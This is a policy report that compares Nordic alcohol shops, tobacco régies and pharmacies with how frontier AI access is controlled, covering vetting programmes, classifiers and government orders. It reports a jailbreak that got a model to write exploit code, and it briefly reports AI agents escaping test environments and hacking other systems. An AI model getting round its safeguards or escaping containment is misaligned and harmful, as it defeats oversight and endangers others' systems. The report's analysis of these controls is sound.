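# Government retail monopolies on harmful goods as a model for controlling access to powerful AI

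## What a government retail monopoly is

In a government retail monopoly, only one seller, usually owned by the state, is allowed to sell a product to consumers. In Sweden, for example, people normally buy wine to drink at home from a chain of state-owned shops, because grocers are not allowed to sell it. Norway, Finland, Iceland and the Faroe Islands have similar shops. Many governments once sold tobacco on comparable terms, and a few still do. People will pay far more for alcohol and tobacco than they cost to make, and both products harm some users and often bystanders too.

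Frontier models, meaning AI models that are among the most capable at a given time, raise a comparable problem because millions of people find them useful and a few could use them to do great damage. Governments have long restricted the sale of desirable but dangerous goods, and parts of that experience may help in deciding who should have access to frontier models and on what terms. Which parts help depends on the details, since a Swedish liquor shop, a Lebanese cigarette factory and a French pharmacy have little in common beyond a law that keeps ordinary shops out of the trade.

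### Prohibition, licensing and monopoly

*Nordic alcohol monopolies* (2025), a report by the World Health Organization's European office, describes three ways a government can deal with an alcohol market. It can forbid the trade, license and regulate private sellers, or take over some or all of the selling itself. Governments face the same choice with other harmful goods.

Under prohibition, nobody may legally sell the product. The sociologist Robin Room (2025) writes in *Attractive but Harmful Commodities* that the United States and a dozen other countries banned the alcohol trade in the two decades after 1915.

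Licensing lets private sellers trade if they hold a permit and follow its conditions. England has required licences to sell alcohol since 1552. A modern licence typically forbids sales to children or drunk people and sales outside set hours, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it if the seller breaks a rule. Room uses two Australian states to show what can happen without this power. Neither licensed tobacco shops, and as cigarette taxes rose, smuggled cigarettes took over much of the trade. Victoria has since begun to introduce a licensing scheme.

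In a government retail monopoly, the government is the seller. It can decide directly how many shops there are, when they open and what they stock, instead of writing rules for private shopkeepers and catching those who break them. It can also pay staff a wage that does not depend on sales, which researchers call disinterested management. Room argues in *Government alcohol monopolies as instruments for public health and welfare*, an essay for EHYT, a Finnish association that works to prevent substance abuse, that a monopoly also has a political advantage, because it takes the place of private sellers, who have a standing interest in lobbying for looser rules. He concedes in *The Monopoly Option*, an interview with the history blog Points, that a government which earns money from sales acquires an interest of its own. The same monopoly, he says, can set prices to maximise profit or restrict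 supply to reduce harm, and governments have used it for both.

Licensing and monopoly are less distinct in practice than in law. In France the state holds the exclusive right to sell tobacco to consumers, but it does so through private tobacconists. According to *Rapport d'information*, a report to the French National Assembly (Woerth and Park, 2021), each tobacconist acts as an agent of the customs service under a renewable three-year contract, must complete professional training and pays a monthly licence fee. In Canada, some provinces with a state liquor chain now also let private stores, even grocers, sell alcohol.

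### Where the monopoly sits in the chain

A monopoly can cover any step from production to retail sale. WHO distinguishes exclusive rights to produce alcoholic drinks, to import and export them, to sell them wholesale to shops and restaurants, and to sell them retail. Retail sales include both drinks served on the premises and containers sold to take away. A government may hold one or several of these rights. In the United States, *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* (Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues, 2018) counts seventeen states that control the wholesale trade in spirits or wine, thirteen of which also control retail sales.

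A government can monopolize retail without monopolizing import or wholesale. Sweden and Finland had to give up their import and wholesale monopolies on alcohol when they joined the European Union in 1995, but they kept their shops. This still suited the purpose of the system because, as the British drug-policy group Transform (2020) argues, the main risks to health from commercial selling arise at the retail end, where sellers compete for customers. Transform adds that state monopolies on production are rarer, partly because countries often import their alcohol and tobacco. Its examples are China's tobacco industry and, until 1992, Russia's vodka industry.

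### Revenue first, health later

Room (2021) writes in *Alcohol monopolies* that before about 1850, governments took over the sale of alcohol mainly to raise money. They had no general sales or income taxes to rely on, and alcohol sold for well above its cost. The Russian state's taverns, the *kabaks*, belong to this tradition, as do the older monopolies on tobacco, salt and opium.

The Nordic monopolies have a different origin. In the late nineteenth century, industrial towns in northern Europe had a serious problem with spirits, and temperance movements pressed governments to act. Finland, Iceland and Norway each tried prohibition in the early twentieth century, while Sweden rationed alcohol and Denmark relied on higher taxes and tighter controls on spirits. Under prohibition, smuggling and illicit distilling grew, the economy suffered, and the governments repealed the bans and set up state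 sellers. Sweden could draw on the experience of some of its towns, which had already taken drinking places out of private hands under the Gothenburg system. In 1955 it created a single national company, Systembolaget. Most of the North American monopolies date from the 1920s and 1930s and also followed the repeal of prohibition.

Failed prohibition did not always lead to a monopoly meant to protect health. Tsar Nicholas II banned alcohol sales in 1914, Russians turned to homemade spirits, and the treasury lost a large part of its income. In 1923 the Soviet government set up its own alcohol monopoly, which became a major source of state revenue and remained one until the Soviet Union ended.

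### The Nordic alcohol shops

Five state enterprises run the Nordic alcohol shops. Each has the exclusive right to sell drinks above a set strength for people to take away. Grocers may sell weaker drinks, and bars and restaurants serve by the glass under separate rules. The monopoly shops close on Sundays and run no discounts or promotions. They refuse customers under 18 or 20, depending on the country and sometimes on the strength of the drink. They keep products away from the checkouts to discourage impulse buying, and the larger Swedish stores have a "second thoughts trolley" near the till where customers can leave a bottle they have decided not to buy.

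The following figures come from WHO. The shares leave out alcohol that official sales figures miss, such as bottles that travellers bring home.

| Country or territory | Monopoly | Exclusive right to sell drinks above | Shops | Share of recorded alcohol sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Systembolaget | 3.5% alcohol | 452 (2023) | 83% (2022) |
| Iceland | Vínbúðin | 2.25% | 50 | 68% (2023) |
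| Norway | Vinmonopolet | 4.7% | 348 (2023) | 50% (2022) |
| Finland | Alko | 8% (5.5% for ready-mixed drinks made with spirits) | 372 (2023) | 39% (2022) |
| Faroe Islands | Rúsdrekkasøla Landsins | 2.8% | 6 | no data |

Government retail monopolies therefore differ greatly in how much they control. Systembolaget sells most of the alcohol that Swedes drink, while Alko sells well under half of what Finns drink, largely because Finnish grocers can sell ordinary beer. The table probably overstates Alko's current share, since the figure dates from before June 2024, when Finland let grocers sell fermented drinks of up to 8 per cent alcohol.

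Supporters of the model point out that these countries drink little by European standards. In 2019 the average adult in the European Union drank 11.0 litres of pure alcohol, and the average was well below that in all four Nordic states with a monopoly. This comparison is weak evidence on its own. The same countries also tax alcohol heavily and restrict its marketing, and Finland's rate of deaths from alcohol is close to the European average despite its monopoly. WHO is also not fully independent here, since the governments of Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden helped to pay for the report and Room is one of its writers. Better evidence comes from places that ended a monopoly, where researchers could compare drinking before and after.

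### The tobacco régie

A régie is a state tobacco monopoly, usually set up to raise revenue and often covering manufacture as well as sale. The French one goes back to the seventeenth century, when Louis XIV's minister Colbert created a royal monopoly on making and selling tobacco. According to the French Sénat, the state company that ran its modern successor controlled everything from production to retail sale until 1970. France has since opened manufacture to competition but kept the retail monopoly. Woerth and Park find a similar arrangement in only three other EU countries: Spain, Italy and Austria.

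Lebanon still has the older, fuller form of monopoly. Its *Régie* reports to the finance ministry and holds the exclusive right to buy local tobacco leaf and to manufacture, distribute, import and export tobacco products. *The Lebanese Regie state-owned tobacco monopoly* (Alaouie, Branston and Bloomfield, 2022) examines it because several researchers have proposed a tobacco monopoly that would take control of the supply in order to shrink it. The paper found seven such proposals, none of which any country had put into practice.

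A government can run different monopolies for opposite reasons. Italy took over salt and tobacco in 1862 to raise as much money as possible, according to *History*, an account by ADM, the Italian customs and monopolies agency. The state also held a monopoly on quinine, the malaria drug, which it ran without profit for medical purposes.

### The licensed pharmacy

Pharmacies are usually licensed rather than run as government monopolies, but they restrict access more finely than liquor shops do. For stronger medicines, a doctor must decide that the patient should have the drug, and a pharmacist must check and approve the prescription before dispensing the drug.

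France regulates pharmacies especially tightly. Only pharmacists may own one, and the authorities grant a new licence only if the number of inhabitants and the location of existing pharmacies justify it. WHO's *Community pharmacists on the frontline of health care* reports that the town of Montélimar has thirteen pharmacies, each serving about 2,500 people. Sweden has roughly one Systembolaget shop for every 23,000 inhabitants. Both governments decide how many shops there will be, but France does so to spread access evenly and Sweden does so to limit it.

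Pharmacists earn their living from what they sell, and disinterested management was meant to remove that profit motive. In 2009 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that pharmacists seek profit like anyone else, but reasoned that their training, professional experience and responsibility temper that interest. Sweden once ran its pharmacies as a state monopoly, but has since left medicines to licensed sellers while keeping its state monopoly on retail alcohol sales.

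### Harm from volume and harm from rare misuse

These institutions guard against two kinds of harm, and a control that works on one may do almost nothing about the other.

Harm from volume rises with the total amount used across the population. Liver disease is the standard example for alcohol, because more people develop it when a country drinks more. Antibiotic resistance is the clearest example among medicines. Each course of treatment gives bacteria another chance to adapt, so the harm grows with the number of courses, including those that doctors rightly prescribe. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a plausible example for AI, if it spreads as people spend more hours talking to them.

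Harm from rare misuse comes from a few people who use a product for a dangerous purpose. A thief may get a victim drunk on spirits to rob them. Someone may buy cold tablets and turn the pseudoephedrine in them into methamphetamine. With a frontier model, the fear is that a user will get help with a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital's computers.

A seller can reduce the harm caused by how much people drink, such as cirrhosis, without knowing who is at risk. Room notes in his essay for EHYT that the heaviest 15 per cent of drinkers typically account for more than half of all the alcohol drunk. Fewer shops, shorter hours and higher prices reach those drinkers along with everyone else. Some leakage is tolerable, because if one drinker in ten buys abroad, the policy still works on the other nine.

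The expected harm from rare misuse is roughly the number of people who intend harm, times the chance that any one of them gets the product, times the chance that the attempt succeeds, times the damage if it does. Total sales are not a factor. If a provider cut every customer's use of a model by a fifth, a would-be attacker would still have plenty, but refusing only the attacker would remove the danger with almost no loss of sales. Leakage also matters much more, because the people who look for ways around the controls are disproportionately the people the controls are meant to stop.

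Most of the evidence on alcohol monopolies concerns the volume of alcohol sold, although their staff also refuse customers who are drunk or too young. A pharmacy checks each buyer against a prescription, which makes it a closer model for preventing rare misuse. How useful either is as a guide to frontier models depends on whether one worries more about the overall volume of use or about rare misuse.

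### The step from liquor shops to AI

Nobody appears to have published a full proposal to sell access to frontier models through a state retail monopoly. The nearest published parallel, the 2026 blog essay *Hypothesis*, describes an existing system and does not recommend one. *Hypothesis* compares China's rules for AI with its tobacco monopoly. It argues that the Chinese state does not need to build the models because its filing requirements and safety reviews already determine which models may lawfully reach the public. In response to the objection that this is just ordinary regulation, it argues that rules which leave only a few approved suppliers produce a concentrated market, whatever the law calls it. But several private companies compete to sell to the Chinese public, so the arrangement is a strict form of licensing, not a retail monopoly.

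Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues for an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions would build and run models under democratic control. Private companies would still sell their own models, but would have to match or beat the public ones to win customers. Unlike a Nordic-style retail monopoly, the state would have no exclusive right to sell, and its aim would be to improve what people can get rather than limit it.

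Public health researchers have already taken that pattern from one good and applied it to another. *A Public Health Framework for Legalized Retail Marijuana* (2016) recommended a state monopoly on cannabis, citing the Nordic alcohol systems as a model, and some Canadian provinces now sell cannabis through state shops. Room wants more borrowing of this kind, with an evaluation at each step, among tobacco, alcohol, gambling and sugary drinks, but he does not include AI.

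Each feature on the list has to be applied to AI separately, because a government can adopt some without the others. Under a production monopoly, the state would train all frontier models itself, whereas under a retail monopoly, private firms would train them and one public body would decide who may use them. Studies of alcohol, tobacco and medicines can show what each feature did for those goods, but extending their findings to AI is an inference by analogy that no experiment has yet tested. AI also differs from these goods in how closely its use can be monitored. A liquor shop can't track what a customer does with a bottle after leaving, but with hosted access, where the model stays on its provider's computers, the provider can record what a customer does with it and cut the customer off partway through.

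## How access to the strongest AI models is controlled today

The companies that train frontier models sell them directly, mostly as hosted access, and set their own rules on what each customer may do. No government sells these models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to reserve their models' most dangerous abilities for customers whose identity and work they had checked. Governments also intervened, but they mostly dealt with whole models and left the companies to choose individual customers.

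Both companies started with cybersecurity, where a model that can find weaknesses in software helps owners fix them but also helps intruders get in. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from either. Refusing every such request would shut out defenders, so both companies set up trusted access programmes, which give verified users abilities withheld from everyone else.

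### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that OpenAI launched on 5 February. Ordinary customers use models that OpenAI has trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as for help stealing passwords, and automated monitors look for signs of suspicious activity. The monitors sometimes interrupt honest security work, and customers who want fewer interruptions have to prove who they are.

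According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals seeking trusted cyber access from OpenAI must pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check, the kind banks run on new clients, both handled by Persona. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device when deciding how much of its models' cyber ability the person may use. Researchers who need a more permissive model can ask to join a further, invitation-only programme. Even verified users may not steal data, make or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

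OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike among the large organisations that joined early. OpenAI also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US and British governments' AI testing bodies so they could examine its abilities and safeguards. It set aside $10 million in usage credits for teams with less money.

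Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, such as a USB security key. Members who do not comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access. The passkey protects against a thief who has stolen a verified member's password, but OpenAI has to rely on monitoring to catch a member who passes the ID check honestly and later turns to crime.

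### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, while only vetted customers can buy Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the two differ only in their safeguards.

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When a classifier blocks a request, an older and less capable Claude model answers it instead.

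Anthropic has since moved the line by letting Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. The model still hands over requests to write exploits (code that uses a vulnerability to break in), to do penetration testing (in which a company hires people to attack its own systems), and to do research and development in the life sciences. Anthropic can move this line with each release, whereas a Nordic government needs to change the law to move the line between the beer sold by grocers and the stronger drinks sold in state shops.

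Mythos reached its first customers in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a scheme for organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic later extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 6 October, it opened a broader access route with three tiers (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A "red team" is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.

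| Tier | What it unlocks | Who may apply | What an applicant must show | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Individuals and organisations | Verified identity, a description of the security work, basic account security | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Also evidence of a genuine testing operation, stricter account and device controls, background checks | 75 | Two weeks |
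| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Also authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier does not allow | 25 | None |

To qualify for the middle tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also produce a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic discourages LinkedIn profiles and screenshots as proof and prefers public registers that it can check itself.

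Anthropic may reject some applicants for reasons unrelated to their competence. According to an October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers whether an applicant's legal environment puts it at risk of being forced to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, but decides on applications for the two lower tiers itself.

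Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate permission, and the clients may receive only finished work or use a tightly restricted tool, without putting questions to the model themselves. Without these limits, an approved buyer could resell access to customers Anthropic has not checked.

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, and one that serves clients without approval may be removed. Users must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse, though some customers are exempt. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and can still use the generally available models.

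A second programme covers the life sciences, where the worry is help with biological weapons. Anthropic developed it with the US government. Approved researchers get Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All the other safeguards stay in place, so approval does not also let a biologist use the model to write software exploits.

These restrictions disadvantage the people they keep out. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) cites reports from some members of the company's earlier limited programme that they found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. The article promotes Mythos to government agencies, and it is unclear how many of these flaws a less restricted model would also have found. Still, if even a modest share could be found only with Mythos, a defender who waits months for approval leaves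 real weaknesses open to attack.

### The executive order of June 2026

The US government's first general scheme for frontier models is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* describes the scheme. A developer can consult the government on whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before giving the model to any other trusted partner. The evaluators measure the model's cyber abilities against a classified benchmark.

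The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence, permit or clearance, so a company can decline the review and release its model anyway. The scheme is therefore further from a retail monopoly than ordinary alcohol licensing is. It reportedly also excludes open models.

A company may still find it hard to refuse. The federal government buys AI services, funds research and controls exports, and Campus Technology points out that it could expect companies seeking contracts or funding to participate. The White House finished the framework on time but did not publish it, and in August five Democratic senators asked for public criteria and an explanation of how developers could appeal.

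### The directive of 12 June and its reversal

Ten days after the order, the government also used a direct command to restrict access. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

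Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic shut them down late the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, regarded the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to determine users' nationality.

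The trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its argument is serious, because blocking one model does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern.

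The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Fable 5 was still offline at that point (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, probably because Anthropic already knew who its Mythos customers were but knew little about the general public using Fable.

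On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Wider access to Mythos took longer. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to US organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating with the government to admit others.

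Hosted access let Anthropic withdraw Fable from all its customers in one evening. A shop assistant can check a customer's age on an identity card, but Anthropic had no comparable check for nationality, so a rule aimed at foreigners became a ban on all customers.

### Powers in the European Union

The EU has written its powers into a published law, the AI Act. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information and documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. The office can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts this with the American order, under which the government sets a classified threshold and looks at the model before anyone else outside the company.

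Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, in a story Reuters carried, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

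The European Commission's powers apply to companies and their models. The Commission can keep a model off the market, but the powers RUSI describes don't make it responsible for deciding which biologists or security firms may use a model's restricted abilities. The provider decides that, as in most of the American system.

### Bills in the US Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the US government the formal power that the executive order does not grant. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

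Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, though it too includes the power to block.

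Approving a model before release is like approving a medicine for sale, which happens before any doctor prescribes it. Companies would still decide who may use an approved model, unless the MONITOR Act also gave the regulator a say in that decision.

Anthropic objected to the June directive but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A company in its position may well prefer a predictable rule, particularly one that also binds its competitors, to a directive that arrives by letter on a Friday afternoon.

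### China's filing rules

China requires providers of many AI services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering the services to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, apply this requirement to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

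The blog essay *Hypothesis* compares these rules to the state tobacco monopoly. It argues that a weaker model with the right approvals can beat a stronger one without them, and that providers will design their products to satisfy regulators.

The filing rules screen services partly for their political influence, while OpenAI and Anthropic screen individual customers for the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

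### The gatekeeper is also the seller

Like a strict retail system, the company programmes check buyers, limit what each may do, restrict resale and keep records. But they lack disinterested management. When Anthropic approves a security firm for Mythos, for example, it gains a paying customer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to the model and $40 per million that the model writes.

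Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the companies' strategy as controlling the strongest cyber models while still making money from them. It also points to AI companies' power to affect which security firms succeed, since a firm with access to the best model has an advantage over a rival that is refused it.

Competition adds to the pressure to approve customers. A customer whom Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI, so each company risks losing business to the other by being strict. Systembolaget can be strict without losing sales to a more relaxed competitor, because the Swedish drinkers it refuses have no other shop they can legally try.

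Companies also have financial reasons to refuse risky applicants. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its newest model over a jailbreak that it considered minor, and an attack carried out with Mythos would probably cost it far more. Refusing an applicant loses a company fairly little revenue, since the applicant can still pay for the ordinary models. These incentives may be enough to make a company careful about obvious criminals, but they are weaker for borderline applicants who would spend a lot, especially since any misuse by them might never be traced back to the seller.

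Government involvement does not automatically remove the conflict of interest. RUSI notes that being a trusted partner of the US government can help a company win public contracts. If the government took the equity stakes in AI companies that Trump has favoured, it would share the sellers' interest in higher sales. At present, only Anthropic's top cyber tier has someone other than the seller regularly examining individual applications. The US government does this alongside Anthropic, which charges for the access.

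## What happens when an alcohol monopoly is ended

When a government ends an alcohol monopoly, private shops open in large numbers, stay open longer and advertise, and prices change. Researchers who compare drinking before and after are measuring the combined effect of these changes. Most have found that people bought more alcohol after the monopoly ended, but their estimates range from almost no increase to a fourfold one. The largest estimates are for wine in places where people had drunk little of it.

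*The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies* (Gapstur, Mariosa and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working group at IARC, the WHO's cancer research agency, found "sufficient evidence", its strongest grade, that government monopolies or other coordinated sets of alcohol policies reduce drinking. The evidence on monopolies came from thirteen studies of cases where a government had weakened or ended its monopoly.

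### Iowa in the 1980s

Iowa ended its monopoly on bottled wine in July 1985 and its retail monopoly on spirits in March 1987. Points' *Washington State's Prop. 1183* describes how roughly 800 private wine outlets and 400 spirits outlets replaced about 200 state stores. Iowa also legalised Sunday sales, extended opening hours, allowed advertising and let customers buy on credit.

Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder studied monthly sales with an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change in the law and measures how far actual sales depart from it. They compared Iowa with the other 47 contiguous states to avoid mistaking a nationwide shift in taste for an effect of Iowa's law. Their results appear in the evidence tables of the Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, a systematic review produced under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention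 (CDC). Wine sales rose 93 per cent. After the 1987 change, spirits sales rose 9.5 per cent and wine sales fell by about 12 per cent, apparently because some drinkers switched from wine to spirits.

Harold Mulford and his Iowa colleagues Ledolter and Fitzgerald studied the same events in *Alcohol availability and consumption* (1992) and concluded that the new shops had no lasting effect on sales. The Community Guide converts their results into a rise of 0.5 per cent for wine and 0.7 per cent for spirits. Mulford's team also surveyed Iowans in 1985, 1986 and 1989 and found no increase in the share who drank heavily or had a drinking problem.

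The dispute continued in 1996. Mulford and Fitzgerald objected that Wagenaar and Holder had mishandled sales of wine coolers, bottled mixtures of wine and fruit juice that had recently become popular. If coolers became popular in the same years as the new law, researchers who counted carelessly would mistakenly attribute the growth in their sales to the law. Wagenaar and Holder denied the error and replied that Mulford's team had changed how it measured consumption partway through. Mulford and Fitzgerald also complained that official reports were treating the larger estimate as settled fact.

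*Alcohol Retail Privatization* (Cook, 2012), which is independent of both teams, reports that between 1984 and 1990 wine sales rose 50 per cent in Iowa while they declined across the Midwest. Spirits sales fell 11.5 per cent in Iowa and 11.9 per cent across the region. On these figures, Wagenaar and Holder were right that Iowans bought more wine, though perhaps not as much more as they estimated, and Mulford's team was right about spirits. Points reaches a similar view of spirits from a longer series, in which sales jumped briefly in 1987 and then kept falling until the mid-1990s.

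### More wine, but not much more alcohol

Several North American governments, including Iowa's, opened part of the alcohol trade to private shops. The table gives the Community Guide's estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where the Guide reports them.

| Place and date | Drinks that private shops could now sell | Change in sales of those drinks | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
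| Idaho, 1971 | Table wine | +150% | 129% to 173% |
| Maine, 1971 | Table wine | +137% | 113% to 164% |
| Alabama, 1973 and 1980 | Table wine | +42% | 13% to 78% |
| New Hampshire, 1978 | Table wine | +13% | 1% to 26% |
| Quebec, 1978 | Some wine, in grocery stores | +10.5% | 7% to 14% |
| Montana, 1979 | Table wine | +75% | 57% to 96% |
| West Virginia, 1981 | Table wine | +48% | 41% to 56% |
| Iowa, 1985 | Wine | +93% (Wagenaar and Holder); +0.5% (Mulford's team) | 80% to 107% for the higher estimate |
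| Iowa, 1987 | Spirits | +9.5% (Holder and Wagenaar); +0.7% (Mulford's team) | 6% to 13% for the higher estimate |
| Alberta, in stages to 1994 | All alcohol | +5% | 1% to 9% |

The wine figures look dramatic partly because these states sold so little wine before privatisation. Idaho went from about 70 wine outlets to 1,000, and Maine from 65 to 1,400. Cook compared sales in 1970 and 1990 in seven states that privatised wine. In the median state, wine's share of all alcohol sold rose from 4.9 to 13.2 per cent, nearly reaching the national share, which rose from 10.9 to 13.6 per cent.

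Cook estimates that privatisation raised wine sales by about 80 per cent in the long run but total alcohol sales by only about 9 per cent. He calls the 9 per cent a rough guide, since he did not adjust for other changes in taxes, rules and population over the twenty years. Total sales are the more relevant figure for cirrhosis, because alcohol damages the liver whether it comes from wine or beer.

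Alberta is the clearest case of a government privatizing its whole alcohol trade. According to *Alcohol beverage control, privatization and the geographic distribution of alcohol outlets*, the number of outlets rose from 310 to 983 within ten years. Spirits sales rose 12 per cent, wine and beer sales changed little, and total sales rose about 5 per cent. The same study found no clear effect on traffic deaths.

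Estimates of how Quebec's wine sales changed after 1978 depend on the control group. One study compared Quebec with the rest of Canada and found a 10.5 per cent rise. Another compared it only with Ontario and found an 8 per cent fall.

### Washington State in 2012

Washington voters ended a 79-year-old state monopoly on spirits in 2011, by 58 per cent to 42. During the campaign, opponents cited a CDC estimate that privatisation raises sales by 48 per cent. That was the median rise in sales of whichever type of drink was privatised, and most of the cases concerned wine. Cook warned shortly after the vote that the wine results were a poor guide to spirits.

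Private shops took over liquor sales in Washington in June 2012. *Deregulation through Direct Democracy* (Illanes and Moshary, 2019), a draft marked as preliminary, compares the state with neighbouring Oregon, which kept its monopoly. The number of outlets in Washington quadrupled. Prices rose 11 per cent because the new law added fees of 10 per cent on distributors and 17 per cent on retailers to replace the state's lost profits. The volume of spirits sold still rose about 13 per cent, probably because the convenience of buying liquor in supermarkets outweighed the higher prices.

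Studies of household purchases give different answers. *Household Monthly Alcohol Purchases After Washington's Privatization of Liquor* (Barnett, Coe and colleagues, 2019) tracked what households bought to drink at home and found a 26 per cent rise in monthly alcohol purchases, according to IARC's working group. Illanes and Moshary, who also used a panel of households, found that the chance of a household buying spirits in a given month rose from 7.6 to 15.1 per cent in the six months or so around the change. Such a short period may include people stocking up or trying the new shops, which would help to explain why the panel shows a much larger jump than the state's sales records.

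A release from the Alcohol Research Group (2016), an American research institute, reported that spirits use per person changed little after Washington privatised liquor sales. William Kerr, one of the researchers, had also estimated how much Washington residents were buying across the state line. Sales in Oregon's border stores rose when Washington's prices did. Washington's tax records miss those purchases, so counting only in-state sales understates what residents drank. The release concludes, however, that the cross-border trade was too small to affect tax revenue much.

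Opponents of privatisation had predicted more drunk driving and illness. In *Privatization that worked*, an article for the free-market Washington Policy Center, Kimball argues that these predictions did not come true. He has partial support from Illanes and Moshary, who found no change in drunk driving or emergency admissions to match the rise in sales. But cirrhosis and cancer take years to develop, so a study that ends a few years after a change in the law would miss most cases. The results from British Columbia, where private liquor shops opened alongside government ones in the 2000s, are more worrying. Researchers compared 89 local areas there and found that alcohol-related deaths rose 3.25 per cent for every 20 per cent increase in the density of private shops.

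Shoppers in Washington did not clearly gain either. Private retailers stocked far fewer products than the state stores, which had carried about 1,300 each on average, and Illanes and Moshary calculate that most consumers ended up worse off. They acknowledge that this seems at odds with the rise in purchases, and that they took their estimates of what drinkers value from a study of Pennsylvania.

### Poland after 1990

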